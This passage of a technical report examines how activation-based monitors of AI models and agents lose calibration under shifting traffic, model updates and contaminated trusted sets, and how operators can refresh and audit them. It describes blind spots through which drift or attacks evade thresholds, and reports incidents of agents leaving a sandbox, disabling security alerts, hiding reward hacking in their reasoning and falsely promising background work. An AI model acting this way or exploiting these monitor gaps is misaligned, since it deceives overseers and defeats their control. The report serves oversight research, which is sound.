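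If only the dangerous scores fall, the number of alarms hardly changes. With 100 dangerous exchanges in a million, the daily number of alarms would drop from about 10,075 to 10,037, well within ordinary daily variation.

A monitor's overall false-alarm rate can stay on target even when the data have changed. If the rate doubles to 2% on chats and falls to nearly zero on agent runs, an even mix of the two still gives about 1%. Gao therefore treats the rate on new data as a diagnostic of transfer, not as proof that the new data match the old. His AgentDojo monitor did not keep its false-alarm rate on target.

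### From curated instructions to real users

The most direct measurements come from Tehabsim and colleagues, who set thresholds on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, the collection of curated instructions, and applied them to prompts that real people had typed. They tested five detectors, four of which use a model's internals: a linear probe, MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (the weight changes that training on it would cause) with those of reference prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations. The fifth detector, a baseline, measures only how improbable the text is.

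Each detector had a false-positive budget of 5%. The table gives the share of harmless prompts each detector flagged in ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts to a chatbot.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
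| Text improbability | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, some overshoot could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone would seldom push the rate above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 detector-model pairs exceeded that. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs exceeded the 5% budget, though one only barely, at 5.2%.

The number of calibration prompts does not explain the gap. Calibrated on equally small samples of ToxicChat, MTK flagged fewer harmless ToxicChat prompts than it had with the Dolly threshold. A few suspicious prompts do not explain the gap either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little. Some of the remaining "harmless" WildChat prompts may be mislabelled, because they were labelled automatically.

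MTK and the probe overshot partly because their reference data also included Dolly prompts. The researchers had removed exact duplicates from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled the reference data and got lower scores than real users' prompts did. Removing shared examples from R and C is therefore not enough if both come from the same narrow source. This resemblance can't explain all of the overshoot, because the text baseline has no reference data and still overshot on all four models.

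An evaluation that used only Dolly would not have revealed the problem. On Llama-2, MTK's false-alarm rate on new Dolly prompts was close to 5%, and it caught 92.9% of attacks from nanoGCG, a tool that appends an optimised string to a harmful request. MTK's developers had reported 95%. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, MTK caught 42.9% of the same attacks. Both figures are rough because there were only 42 attacks, but the drop is much too large to be noise.

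Recalibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts returned MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell more generally. Averaged over twelve families of jailbreaks, the linear probe's detection rate fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The attacks were as easy to recognise as before, but the Dolly thresholds had caught more of them by also flagging a large share of ordinary users.

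At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. The probe reached that rate on Llama-3, where MTK caught only 17.4% despite having the highest average AUROC, 0.962.

HiddenDetect on Mistral was the only case that erred by flagging too few prompts. With the Dolly threshold, it flagged 2.6% of harmless prompts from ToxicChat, 1.6% of those from WildChat, and 3.7% of attacks. An operator watching only false alarms might have picked it as the best of the 20 detectors. Recalibration raised its detection rate to 9.4%, which is still hardly useful, because HiddenDetect ranks attacks poorly on Mistral.

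Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, in both directions, than from Dolly to either one, though the transfer was not exact. When an operator has no traffic of its own, real user traffic from elsewhere therefore seems a better starting point than curated instructions. Neither ToxicChat nor WildChat contains agent runs, so these results do not show what would substitute well for agent traffic.

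### What e-mail filters add

Spam and phishing filters have the same problem, and researchers have more kinds of harmless mail to test them on. These filters read text rather than activations, so the results are only an analogy. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) trained and calibrated phishing detectors on older public mail, with a 1% false-positive budget, and tested them on a collection from 2025. When the harmless mail used for training and calibration dated from around 2002, trained classifiers flagged 20.2% to 22.9% of the legitimate new messages. They still flagged at least 8.9% when the threshold was set above the score of every legitimate message in the calibration data.

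False positives were much more common when the harmless examples came from a narrow source. A classifier based on word frequencies flagged 8.8% of legitimate new mail when its harmless examples came from broad mailing-list traffic, and 71.7% when they came from a single academic list. But the source affected that classifier's training as well as its threshold. Hakim and colleagues' own detector isolates the effect on the threshold, because it scores a message almost entirely by its similarity to known phishing and uses legitimate mail only to set the threshold. It flagged 1.4% with the broad source and 26.9% with the narrow one. This is good evidence that narrow calibration data alone can produce a threshold that flags far too much legitimate mail.

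Leaving harmless mail out of the score reduced the overshoot by a factor of 2.7 to 6.1, depending on the source. This design is not possible for an anomaly detector, which learns only from harmless examples. A probe could be made to depend less on its harmless examples, with some loss of detection. With the 2002 source, the phishing detector caught 86.4% of phishing, while the trained classifiers caught at least 98%. The phishing detector is also unlikely to recognise an attack unlike any in its index.

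Some changes of source do less damage. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) calibrated three classifiers on one collection of legitimate mail and tested them on another. The false-alarm limit was set at 1%, and the highest rate in testing was 2.1%.

### Novelty and danger

Some changes in traffic are harmless, such as a new customer asking about chemistry in Portuguese, a developer installing a browser tool, or an update altering the chat template. Other changes are what the monitor is meant to detect, such as an agent starting to hide failures from its user or work around a restriction it used to respect. A rough way to separate them is to ask whether the change is in the model's input or in how the model responds to it. This works fairly well for sabotage monitors but badly for misuse monitors, because a jailbreak is itself an unusual input.

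An anomaly score does not distinguish harmless changes from dangerous behaviour. Suppose harmless activations are centred on (0, 0), with variance 1 in each direction and no correlation. Harmless use of a new tool moves them to (5, 0), and sabotage moves them to (0, 5). Both score 5, so any threshold high enough to allow the new tool also allows the sabotage.

The new tool and sabotage change the activations differently, and the operator could use this difference in two ways. A probe with weights (0, 1) scores the tool 0 and the sabotage 5, but training it requires examples of sabotage. The operator could instead add runs with the new tool to the reference data. If these runs made up half the data, the tool's score would fall to 0.9 and the sabotage would still score 5.1. This works here because the two changes point in different directions. If sabotage also moved activations towards (5,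 0), adding the tool runs would hide it. In either case, someone must first establish that the new runs are harmless, which cannot be determined from the score.

A probe can also respond to the model's input instead of what the model does with it. One kind of probe in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* detected that a prompt had told the model to deceive, whether or not the model then succeeded. Such a probe could help catch a model acting on deceptive instructions, but it gives little assurance about an agent that decides on its own to mislead its user halfway through a task.

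Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, proves a limit that applies to every rule for deciding when a stream of scores has gone wrong. Write each score as

score = harmless drift + effect of the fault + noise,

and suppose the operator requires the rule to keep false alarms within α for every drift in some class. If a fault moves the scores exactly as one of those drifts would, the two streams have the same distribution. The rule must then raise an alarm with the same probability in both, which is at most α. A cleverer statistic or a longer wait makes no difference.

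The blind spot is also wider than the tolerance. Suppose the rule must tolerate harmless drift of up to 0.1 points a day in either direction. A fault that adds 0.2 points a day can coincide with harmless drift of −0.1, and the net rise of 0.1 looks like permitted drift. After 50 days the fault has added 10 points, and the rule is still no more likely to raise an alarm than on harmless traffic. Atarmla shows that for drifts limited by speed, the blind spot extends to exactly twice the tolerated speed.

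The theorem covers a rule that uses only the scores. An operator usually knows more, such as when a tool went live and which runs used it. If scores also rise in runs without the tool, its installation does not explain the rise. Such records let the operator tolerate a narrower class of changes, which shrinks the blind spot.

Statistical tests for a change in traffic cannot replace that knowledge. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested one that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with an earlier batch. It detected 86.8% of the constructed shifts without a false alarm on a matching stream that had no shift. But most of those shifts replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the new traffic was also more dangerous. On varied production traffic, the test's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong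 recalibrated it on representative data.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If the deployment traffic contains the same kinds of work as the calibration set in different proportions, an operator can correct the threshold without collecting new examples. The method is weighted conformal prediction, from Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. For each case x, let

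w(x) = frequency of cases like x in deployment / their frequency in the calibration data.

With m calibration cases x₁, …, xₘ and a new case x, calibration case i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₘ) + w(x)),

and the new case gets w(x) divided by the same total. The threshold for x is the lowest score t at which the calibration cases scoring t or less have a combined weight of at least 1 − α. In other words, the monitor flags x only if its own weight, plus the weights of all calibration cases that score at least as high, comes to α or less. When all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rule that keeps false alarms within the budget on average.

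Suppose a calibration set contains 900 harmless chats and 100 harmless agent runs. Their scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for chats and 1 for agent runs. Without weighting, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is about 2.59. If deployment traffic is half chats and half agent runs, that threshold flags 3.1% of harmless cases. To correct for this, each case can be weighted by its type's share of deployment traffic divided by its share of the set, which gives 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for a chat and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for an agent run. These weights raise the threshold to about 3.08 and restore the 1% rate. However, detection of dangerous cases with a mean score of 3 falls from 66% to 47%, a tradeoff similar to the one from recalibrating the jailbreak detectors.

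Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on measurements of the noise from aircraft wings, described by five variables. They aimed for a 10% error rate, but a shift in the variables raised the actual rate to 17.8%. Correct weights lowered it to 9.2%, and estimated weights lowered it to 9.0%.

The correction makes the set effectively smaller. A common estimate of the equivalent number of unweighted cases is

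(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)²,

which is 360 for the 1,000 cases above. For a strict budget even this may be too optimistic, because the threshold depends on the highest scores, and those may come mostly from the cases with large weights. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, shows that the relevant divisor is the average weight over the part of deployment traffic where weights are largest, a part as big as the budget. Here that average is 5, so the 1,000 cases are worth about 200, fewer than the 299 needed to certify a 1% budget. The agent runs make up half the traffic, and the set has only 100 of them.

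Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of deployment traffic, so its members each get a weight of 21. At a 5% budget, the average weight in the top 5% of traffic is 5.2, because most of that traffic lies outside the subgroup. At a 1% budget, the subgroup fills the top 1%, so the average weight is 21 and 10,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size below 500. Only about five of the 10,000 would belong to the subgroup.

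The guarantee holds only if the weights are correct and scores within each kind of work have the same distribution as before. A model update that lowers every score breaks the second condition, and no choice of weights can fix that. Reweighting also does not change the scores, so it cannot help a monitor that ranks the new traffic badly.

Estimating the weights is the harder part in practice. The usual method trains a classifier to tell deployment cases from calibration cases. If the classifier gives x a probability p̂ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant that cancels. Such a classifier handles five variables easily, but with thousands it can often separate deployment cases from calibration cases perfectly, and then every calibration case gets a weight near zero.

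Leong found this perfect separation with three of four safety classifiers. The program limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10, and every calibration case ended up at 0.1. Equal weights mean no reweighting, but the program still produced a threshold and gave no warning. On a shift to real jailbreak prompts, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions made the system's set of possible labels include the true label more often, by 33 percentage points for one classifier and 20.5 for another. That improvement is weak evidence for the method, because all of Leong's calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones harmful, which violates the method's assumptions. Anyone who estimates weights from raw activations should still expect perfect separation, which does not depend on that flaw.

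Unlabelled deployment traffic may also contain attacks. If attackers send many disguised requests for help with hacking, the classifier will give more weight to harmless security work in the calibration set, because that work resembles the requests. Security work tends to score high, so the threshold rises when attacks are most frequent.

It is safer to base weights on a few facts that the operator already records, such as the product, the language and the available tools. The weight is then a ratio of two counts, as in the example with chats and agent runs. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a similar shortcut when a change in a simple variable accounts for the whole shift. The operator still has to check that scores have stayed the same within each group.

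### Traffic with no counterpart in the set

Reweighting can only adjust the weights of examples already in the calibration set. If 5% of harmless deployment runs use a browser tool and no calibration run does, w(x) is infinite for those runs, and the guarantee no longer applies.

The effect depends on how the operator applies the method. In Tibshirani and colleagues' version, the new case's own weight counts towards α. With α set at 1% and 1,000 calibration cases whose weights average 1, any case with a weight above about 10.1 exceeds α by itself, so the monitor cannot flag it, whatever its score. This behaviour is cautious when the aim is to predict a quantity, because the prediction then allows any value, but in a monitor it leaves the activity that least resembles the trusted set unflagged.

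Pournaderi analyses a version that uses a single threshold for all cases and leaves out the new case's own weight. Browser runs can then raise alarms, but the threshold comes entirely from other kinds of work. In the worst case, every harmless browser run exceeds it, and the overall false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%.

Bista and colleagues give a general form of this bound. If the total variation distance between harmless deployment traffic and the calibration data is ε, the false-alarm rate is at most α + ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The bound is often loose. When harmless scores rise by 0.5, as in the first table, ε is about 0.20, so the bound is 21%, but the actual rate is 3.4%. The bound also covers only false alarms, because comparing harmless data with other harmless data cannot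 limit the number of missed attacks.

When the calibration set has never covered a tool, such as the browser, the operator should have a language model review every run that uses it, whatever the probe's score, until someone has collected and checked harmless runs for the set. Kramár and colleagues describe a cascade that instead selects cases for review by score. It accepts the probe's verdict when the score is very low or very high and sends the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of prompts, to a language model that reads the text. The cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, but a shift in scores can keep dangerous cases from reaching the language model. If the probe in the first table passed everything below 1.5 without review, it would pass 6.7% of dangerous cases at first and 31% after all scores fell by 1.

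## How can the set be kept valid once the monitor is in use?

Adding recent live traffic to the trusted set is the best way to correct for distribution shift, because it reflects the customers, tools and model version that the monitor now covers. Live traffic is also the most likely source of contamination, because it is where real attacks and misbehaviour happen. If the operator never refreshes the set, the threshold will be out of date. However, refreshing it from unreviewed logs may push the threshold above the scores of the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

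How much this matters depends on the false-alarm budget α. If the share of dangerous cases in the set, ε, exceeds α, even a monitor with perfect ranking catches only α/ε of them. When one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a 1% budget is ten times what such a monitor needs to catch them all. A 0.1% budget is just enough, and if the share rises to 0.2%, the monitor catches only half of the dangerous cases.

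Imperfect monitors lose some performance even below the limit. The table assumes normally distributed scores with standard deviation 1, a mean of 0 for harmless cases and 3 for dangerous ones, and a threshold reset on a very large unreviewed sample.

| Dangerous share of the sample | Detection with a 1% budget | Detection with a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 40% |
| 0.5% | 70% | 19% |

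Under the strict budget, a small sample makes the monitor miss more dangerous cases. Certifying the 0.1% budget takes at least 2,995 cases, and at that minimum the threshold has to be the highest score in the sample. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of this size has a 95% chance of containing at least one dangerous case. Across samples of this size, even a monitor that ranked every dangerous case above every safe one would catch only 32% of dangerous cases on average. A review that removed four fifths of the dangerous cases from the sample would raise this to about 75%.

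So an operator with a 1% budget could probably recalibrate on unreviewed traffic without losing much, if dangerous cases are that rare. But the operator doesn't know the exact share of dangerous cases, and attackers can raise it by sending more attacks. The calculation also covers only calibration data. New reference data change the scores themselves, so it makes sense to refresh the calibration data often, and the reference data rarely and only after a stricter review.

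### A refresh, step by step

The first step in refreshing the set is to draw a random sample of traffic without looking at the monitor's scores. Using only traffic that raised no alarm removes the highest scores, and the error grows with each refresh. With a 1% false-alarm budget, the first refresh would set a threshold that flags 1% of the previously unflagged traffic in addition to the original 1%. After 12 refreshes, the monitor would flag about 12% of harmless cases, even if the traffic had not changed.

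Next, someone has to review the sample by a method that does not read activations. A second probe on the same layer may well miss whatever the first one misses. A language model that reads the transcript makes different mistakes, but it can be misled if it relies on the agent's written reasoning. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. For sensitive work, the reviewer should therefore also compare the transcript with network logs and other records that the agent did not write.

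It helps to wait before reviewing a conversation, because a reviewer who reads it too early could pass misbehaviour as harmless. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used reasoning models to look for misbehaviour in past ChatGPT conversations. In one, the user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran the macro and reported losing everything. In another, the assistant promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work.

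Sheahan chose conversations in which the user's mood got worse, and found that these were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Choosing conversations this way is good for finding unfamiliar problems but poor for calibration, because the sample would contain far too many unhappy users and miss misbehaviour that the user never noticed.

Some cases will remain unclear. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that was a harmless misunderstanding. Such cases should stay out of the reference data. Dropping them from the calibration data could lower the threshold too far if they tend to score high, so the operator should calculate the threshold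 with and without them.

The third step needs a frozen trusted core, a carefully reviewed collection that nobody adds live traffic to. The operator calculates one threshold from the core and another from the reviewed new sample, then compares them. An easy way to compare them is to count the new cases that score above the core's threshold. Suppose each set contains 1,000 independent cases and the core's threshold is its tenth-highest score. If nothing has changed, the count will fall between 3 and 20 about 96% of the time.

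If the count falls outside that range, the operator should investigate before adopting either threshold. For example, if harmless scores have risen by half a standard deviation, about 34 of 1,000 harmless cases will exceed the old threshold. The count would also be about 34 if harmless scores had not changed and 3.2% of the sample were dangerous, in which case about 24 of the 34 would be dangerous. The operator can usually distinguish these explanations by reading the 34 transcripts, but not by comparing thresholds.

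If they turn out to be harmless work with a new tool, the new threshold is right, and the set needs examples of that tool's use. If they include misbehaviour that the first review missed, the operator needs to deal with the incident and review the sample again. Averaging the two thresholds would be wrong in both cases. Until the operator knows which is true, the lower threshold is safer wherever an alarm only triggers a second check.

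A low count deserves the same attention, because it may mean that the new sample lacks difficult cases or that a change to the model has lowered every score, including those of dangerous cases. To check, the operator needs dangerous examples as well as harmless ones. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, and its replay of the Hugging Face incident produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. Replaying known incidents after every refresh would show whether the new threshold still catches them, though a monitor can pass this test and still miss other kinds of misbehaviour.

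### Slow change across many refreshes

Comparing each new sample only with the previous one can miss slow drift. Suppose an agent gradually takes more liberties with its permissions, and the scores of its ordinary runs rise by 0.1 standard deviations a month. Reviewers accept each month's runs because they look much like last month's. Last month's threshold flags about 13 of 1,000 new runs instead of the expected 10, a difference easily explained by chance.

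After a year, the threshold has risen by 1.2, and the monitor still flags 1% of runs each month. If the scores of the dangerous cases in the table have not changed, the monitor now detects 30% of them, down from 75%. The change is clear when current runs are compared with the frozen core, because about 130 of 1,000 exceed the core's threshold.

This is a calculation, and there seems to be no published experiment that follows an activation monitor through repeated refreshes. Gao notes that the 95% guarantee for a threshold does not extend to a series of redeployments that each depend on earlier results. Even if every monthly threshold is set on fresh, independent data and has a 5% risk of exceeding the budget, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 12 will exceed it. Holding the combined risk to 5% raises the minimum number of cases per refresh from 299 to 546 for a 1% budget.

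Reviewers' standards can drift as well. A person who sees an agent skip the same confirmation every week may stop noticing it. A language model used as a reviewer changes when its developer updates it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitors caught significantly more cases with one version of GPT-5.6 than with two others, partly because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for that version. Mixing old cases with known answers into each review would reveal both kinds of drift.

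The core will eventually become outdated too. Once most of an agent's work involves tools that did not exist when the operator built the core, a large gap between thresholds is normal and stops being a useful warning. The operator can then build a second core under the same strict review and keep the first for the kinds of work it still covers. Quietly replacing old core examples with recent traffic would bring back the original problem.

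### Auditing what the probes let through

OpenAI's layered system includes a random check on its own probes. According to NDTV Profit's account of a company post from 29 October 2026, the probes form a first screen tuned to catch as much as possible, even though this causes extra false alarms. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a further layer compares the transcripts with network logs and decides whether to alert a person.

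The reviewing model also receives the random 5% of activity that the probes did not flag. Large reinforcement-learning runs and internal traffic from OpenAI's coding agent go straight to the reviewing model. OpenAI reviews these at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its history, and is moving towards reviewing them at least every 30 minutes.

The arithmetic of such an audit is simple. If the probes miss a behaviour n times, and each occurrence has an independent 5% chance of selection, the audit selects at least one with probability

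1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If an audit has an independent 5% chance of selecting each occurrence of the behaviour, it has a 64% chance of selecting at least one of 20. That chance reaches 95% only at 59 occurrences, so an audit that finds nothing can't rule out 58 at the 95% confidence level. The reviewer must also recognise the behaviour in what is selected. If they do so in four cases out of five, the chance of finding at least one of 20 falls to 56%. If the audit selects whole runs instead, and all 20 occurrences are in one run, the chance of selecting that run is 5%.

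A 5% audit rate is high by current standards. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of part of its internal traffic, and that the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that part of the traffic. At 0.2%, the chance of selecting at least one of 20 occurrences is 4%, and a 95% chance requires about 1,500 occurrences.

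An audit can also give a rough detection rate for real traffic. Suppose the probes flag 80 dangerous exchanges and the 5% audit finds one that they missed. Each audited exchange represents 20, so the best estimate is 20 missed exchanges and a detection rate of 80%. With only one find, however, the 95% range runs from about 42% to 99%. If the behaviour is rare, it takes months of auditing to get a useful estimate, which still excludes any dangerous exchanges the reviewer can't recognise.

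The same reviews can supply data for refreshing the calibration set, as long as the operator corrects the ratio of flagged to passed cases. OpenAI's second layer receives everything the probes flag but only 5% of what they pass, so high scores are heavily overrepresented in its queue. Combining the passed cases in the queue with a random 5% of the flagged ones would produce a representative sample.

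Some traffic will be missing from any such sample. Diario TI reports that the external version of OpenAI's system covers tool use through one of the company's programming interfaces but not through an older one, and that it honours agreements not to retain customers' data. This version does not routinely pass cases to human reviewers at OpenAI. OpenAI adds that its internal traffic reflects the habits of its researchers, and that when safeguards block an action, it cannot see what the model would have done next. Although OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that monitoring now covers most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal one with tools, not all of that traffic is necessarily available for calibration.

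An operator should also avoid training the model against the monitor. OpenAI has observed agents that kept gaming their rewards while hiding it in their reasoning. When a training example triggers one of its monitors, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in training, so the model gains nothing by hiding its behaviour. This evidence concerns written reasoning, but a model trained to avoid a probe's alarms might similarly learn to produce activations that the probe scores as normal. Refreshing the harmless examples would not fix that.

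### When the model changes

A new model version can make stored activations useless, even if every text in the set is still a good example. Suppose a behaviour moves activations from (0, 0) to (0, 5), and a probe with weights (0, 1) scores it 5. After fine-tuning, the same behaviour moves them to (4, 3). The probe now scores it 3, so a monitor with a threshold of 4 misses it. The activations still carry the information, since a probe with weights (0.8, 0.6) would score the behaviour 5 again.

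*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes for four properties on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and kept the probes unchanged. The updates were quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory; LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights; and QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model. Each test combined a model, a property, a layer, an update and one of five versions of the probe.

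| Update | Tests | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The size of the drop depended nearly as much on the property a probe detects as on the update. Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for refusal probes, even though one of the updates specifically retrained refusals. Small changes in AUROC could also hide larger losses at a strict threshold. For probes that detect high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but median detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. In a smaller check, probes that read the model's response lost more (0.082) than probes that read the prompt (0.030), which suggests that monitors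 of an agent's own behaviour may be more affected by updates.

Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the signal had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models and fitted a matrix A that maps each new activation x′ back towards the old one. The old probe then scores Ax′ instead of x′. In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by a lenient standard, which required only recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. Some did much better, such as the personal-information probes that had lost 0.13 to 0.15 and returned almost exactly to their original 0.855.

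The trusted set's texts can also serve as the prompts for this repair. They should be clean for this purpose too, because if the updated model has picked up a bad habit that shows on those prompts, the matrix may map the habit's activations onto the old normal ones. The operator also has to keep either the old model, or its stored activations and the exact texts that produced them.

A probe that still ranks well may need a new threshold. In Shire and Kim's test, an update multiplied false alarms by 15 but hardly changed the AUROC. Realignment and retraining both change the scores again, so recalibration has to come after them.

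Another approach is to describe activations in a way that survives the change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose several hundred example texts as anchors and replace each activation x with its angles to the anchors' activations:

angle to anchor i = arccos( x·aᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖aᵢ‖) ).

When the model changes, the operator runs the anchors through the new version and recomputes the angles. If an update only rotated all activations together, every angle would stay the same. Real updates do more than rotate, but probes that use these angles held up better than ordinary ones when researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models.

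Anchor-based probes even transferred to different models to some extent. On one set of prompts, a probe for unsafe answers had an average AUROC of 0.95 when trained and tested on the same model, and 0.86 when transferred from another model in the study's main pool. An ordinary probe moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B did no better than chance, even though the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. Transfer to newer model families was much less reliable, with an average AUROC of 0.58 for unsafe answers on GPT-OSS-20B. Bakker and Louizos also found larger losses at a 10% false-positive rate than the AUROC suggests. Anchors may save an operator from retraining the probe after a modest model update, but the operator still needs to test it on the updated model.

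A new system prompt also changes the activations, though not the weights. There is little direct evidence on how much this harms monitors. When Bakker and Louizos shortened the prompt's wording on trivia questions, the AUROC of transferred probes changed by only about one point, while that of probes trained on the same model fell by more. A customer's system prompt of several thousand words is a much bigger change, and a new chat template could matter as much.

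After any of these changes, the operator can start by running the frozen core's transcripts through the updated model. The text is the same as before, so any change in the scores comes from how the model represents it. The operator can then have the updated model carry out the core's tasks from the beginning, which shows the additional effect of its own decisions. These new runs need their own review. Until enough of them have been reviewed to set a threshold, a language model should review all of the agent's traffic. OpenAI makes a similar point about alignment evidence in general, saying that evidence that established confidence in the current generation of models may not be enough for the next.

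### What to record for each version

None of these comparisons is possible unless the operator knows exactly what each version of the set contained. The entries below are illustrative.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Sources | Core: 1,000 runs of tasks with checked results. Live: 3,000 runs drawn at random over two weeks, whatever their scores |
| Review method | A language model read every live run after a 14-day wait. Two people read the 100 highest-scoring runs and 299 random ones without seeing the scores |
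| Coverage cells | Number of runs for each kind of work, length, language and system prompt, including the combinations with none |
| Unit | One whole run, scored by its highest turn, with at most one run per task |
| Model version | Weights, fine-tuning, quantization, system prompt, chat template, and the layer and token the monitor reads |
| Thresholds | 2.41 from the core, 2.47 from the live runs, with the reason for adopting one of them |
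| Known gaps | No browser runs, no customers who forbid data retention, few runs longer than a day |

Gao proposes a similar record for the whole monitor. It includes what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations relative to the agent's action, which groups of cases must not be split between training, calibration and testing, and the burden an alarm imposes. If any of these changes, the monitor counts as a different one, and someone has to show that the old false-alarm rate still applies.

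The record matters even more when one company builds the monitor and another runs it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, presents probes meant to detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. A customer considering such a product should ask which harmless sessions the supplier used to measure false alarms, because the false-alarm rate on successful coding sessions would be a poor guide to the rate on sessions full of failed tests.

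Old versions of the calibration set are worth keeping. When an investigation uncovers previously unrecognised misbehaviour, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026, the operator can search every version for the runs involved, find out when they entered the set, and recalculate the thresholds that depended on them.
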